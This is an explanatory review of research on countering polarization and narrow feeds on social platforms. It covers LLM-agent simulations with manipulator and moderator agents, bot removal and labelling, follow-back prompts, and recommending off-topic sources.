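*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) simulated remedies that would be hard to test on a real platform. The simulated agents wrote posts, read one another's posts, and updated their opinions on a scale from −1 to +1. A few agents that persistently promoted extreme views could noticeably increase polarization, measured as the variance of opinions.

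One kind of remedy turned some agents into moderators. Neutral moderators always held an opinion of 0. Contrarian moderators took the side opposite to most of their contacts. The other kind of remedy changed the platform for everyone:

- showing agents neutral posts from outside the network;
- showing them random earlier posts;
- adding random links between agents;
- making readers ignore half of the posts from agents with strong opinions;
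- making all agents post more often.

Contrarian and neutral moderators both generally reduced polarization when manipulators were present, but neither brought it down to the level of a network without manipulators. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues plot the effects over time but don't give a single figure for their size. Contrarian moderators usually did better than neutral ones. Getting everyone to post more also had a notable effect, because manipulators no longer dominated the conversation.

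When there are no manipulators, contrarian moderators could worsen polarization. Their rule makes a moderator whose contacts lean only slightly in favour, at 0.1 on average, post at −1, so a mild community gets an extreme opponent. The opposing-views bot on Twitter similarly brought strong partisans into people's feeds.

These results all come from simulations with a fixed network, in which nobody could unfollow a moderator. Each run covered a single subject, such as remote work, so showing agents random posts broadened the range of views they saw but not the range of topics. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, showing agents more posts from the other party barely changed who followed whom.

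### Removing bots

Platforms regularly remove bots, but nobody seems to have measured whether this broadens people's feeds or brings their opinions closer together. The evidence comes from simulations that compare networks with and without bots. These don't quite test removal, because a network that never had bots may differ from one that has lost them. People may keep following accounts they discovered through a bot's reposts, just as X users kept following accounts they had found through its algorithm.

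Removing only some of the bots could also reduce polarization just by moving people towards one side's view. If the platform removed one of the two opposed bots that kept Ana and Ben apart in the earlier example, both people would drift towards the remaining bot's view.

Removing a harmless topic-following bot might just take away posts people wanted. A follower who gets all their astronomy news from one bot would have a less varied feed without it.

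### Labelling bots

Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* describes a trial of labels identifying accounts as automated. Ten developers volunteered 532 bots, about 500 of them made by one artist. The labels didn't indicate whether a bot was good or bad. The trial shows that bots can be labelled when their developers are willing, but operators who want their bots to pass for people won't volunteer.

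The best evidence on how people might respond to bot labels is the 2023 follow-back experiment by Mosleh and colleagues, which suggests that labeling a political bot would make its audience smaller and less one-sided. However, the accounts in that experiment looked automated because of their profiles, whereas a small platform label might be easier to miss.

Labels seem to have less effect once people are reading a message. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports on an experiment in which messages about public policy moved the views of over 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points. Labelling a message as AI-generated did not change this effect, although most participants believed the label. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes research in which labels reduced engagement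 with posts, but adds that many platforms make the labels hard to notice.

A label on AI-written text also wouldn't apply to most of what a topic-following bot reposts, because people wrote those posts. Only a label on the account would show readers that software had selected the posts. Researchers have tested how labels affect following, persuasion and engagement, but apparently not whether they broaden anyone's feed.

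### Encouraging accounts to follow back

Min and colleagues suggest that feeds in Weibo's star-like networks were narrow because the networks lacked mutual links. If so, getting popular accounts to follow some of their followers should help off-topic posts spread. Nobody seems to have tested this in the field.

One obstacle is the number of followers that popular accounts have. If a film star with a million followers follows back 200 of them, only those 0.02% can reach the other fans through the star, and only if the star reposts what they write. Smaller hubs, such as a fan club with 2,000 followers, seem more promising.

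People prefer to follow back accounts on their own political side, so a general prompt to follow back more accounts could create denser groups of like-minded people. In a survey of 990 Twitter users, Mosleh and colleagues also found that people with more polarized views on policy were less willing to follow back a politically neutral account. The people who might benefit most from a wider range of connections may therefore be the least likely to accept them. Martel and colleagues found that links across party lines can also lead to blocking.

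In a fair test, researchers would ask a random half of a group of medium-sized hubs to follow back 50 varied followers each, then compare what the hubs' other followers see in the two halves. They should also survey those followers' opinions, since a broader feed may not change what people think.

### Recommending sources outside the topic

A platform could instead recommend off-topic accounts directly to the hub's followers, which would affect their feeds more predictably than going through the hub. If posts on other topics replaced a random 15% of the posts that the topic-selecting entertainment bots saw on Weibo, the share of entertainment would fall from 64% to 0.85 × 64%, or about 54%. People might find the new posts dull and scroll past them.

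Researchers have tested parts of this idea. The added-news feed shows that a platform can insert unfamiliar sources for months, but it matched them to people's existing interests. *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models* describes a 2023 Twitter experiment that came closer to changing the topic. Its bots replied to people tweeting about popular subjects other than hard news and encouraged them to read the news. The researchers suggest such interventions could reduce polarization, but they tracked what people did on Twitter, not changes in their political views.

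Bots that approach strangers also raise an ethical problem. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* suggests using bots for helpful purposes, such as answering health misinformation with reliable sources, but warns that such bots may put people at risk without their consent. Recommendations that users can switch off avoid much of this problem.

No field experiment seems to have recommended off-topic sources specifically to people in star-like networks. Bluesky may be the easiest place to try this, because outsiders can build feeds that people use in their ordinary accounts. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, argue that this lets researchers test changes without a company's permission. Researchers could give some volunteers a feed with 15% off-topic posts and others an unchanged one, then measure the preferred-topic share and people's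 opinions.
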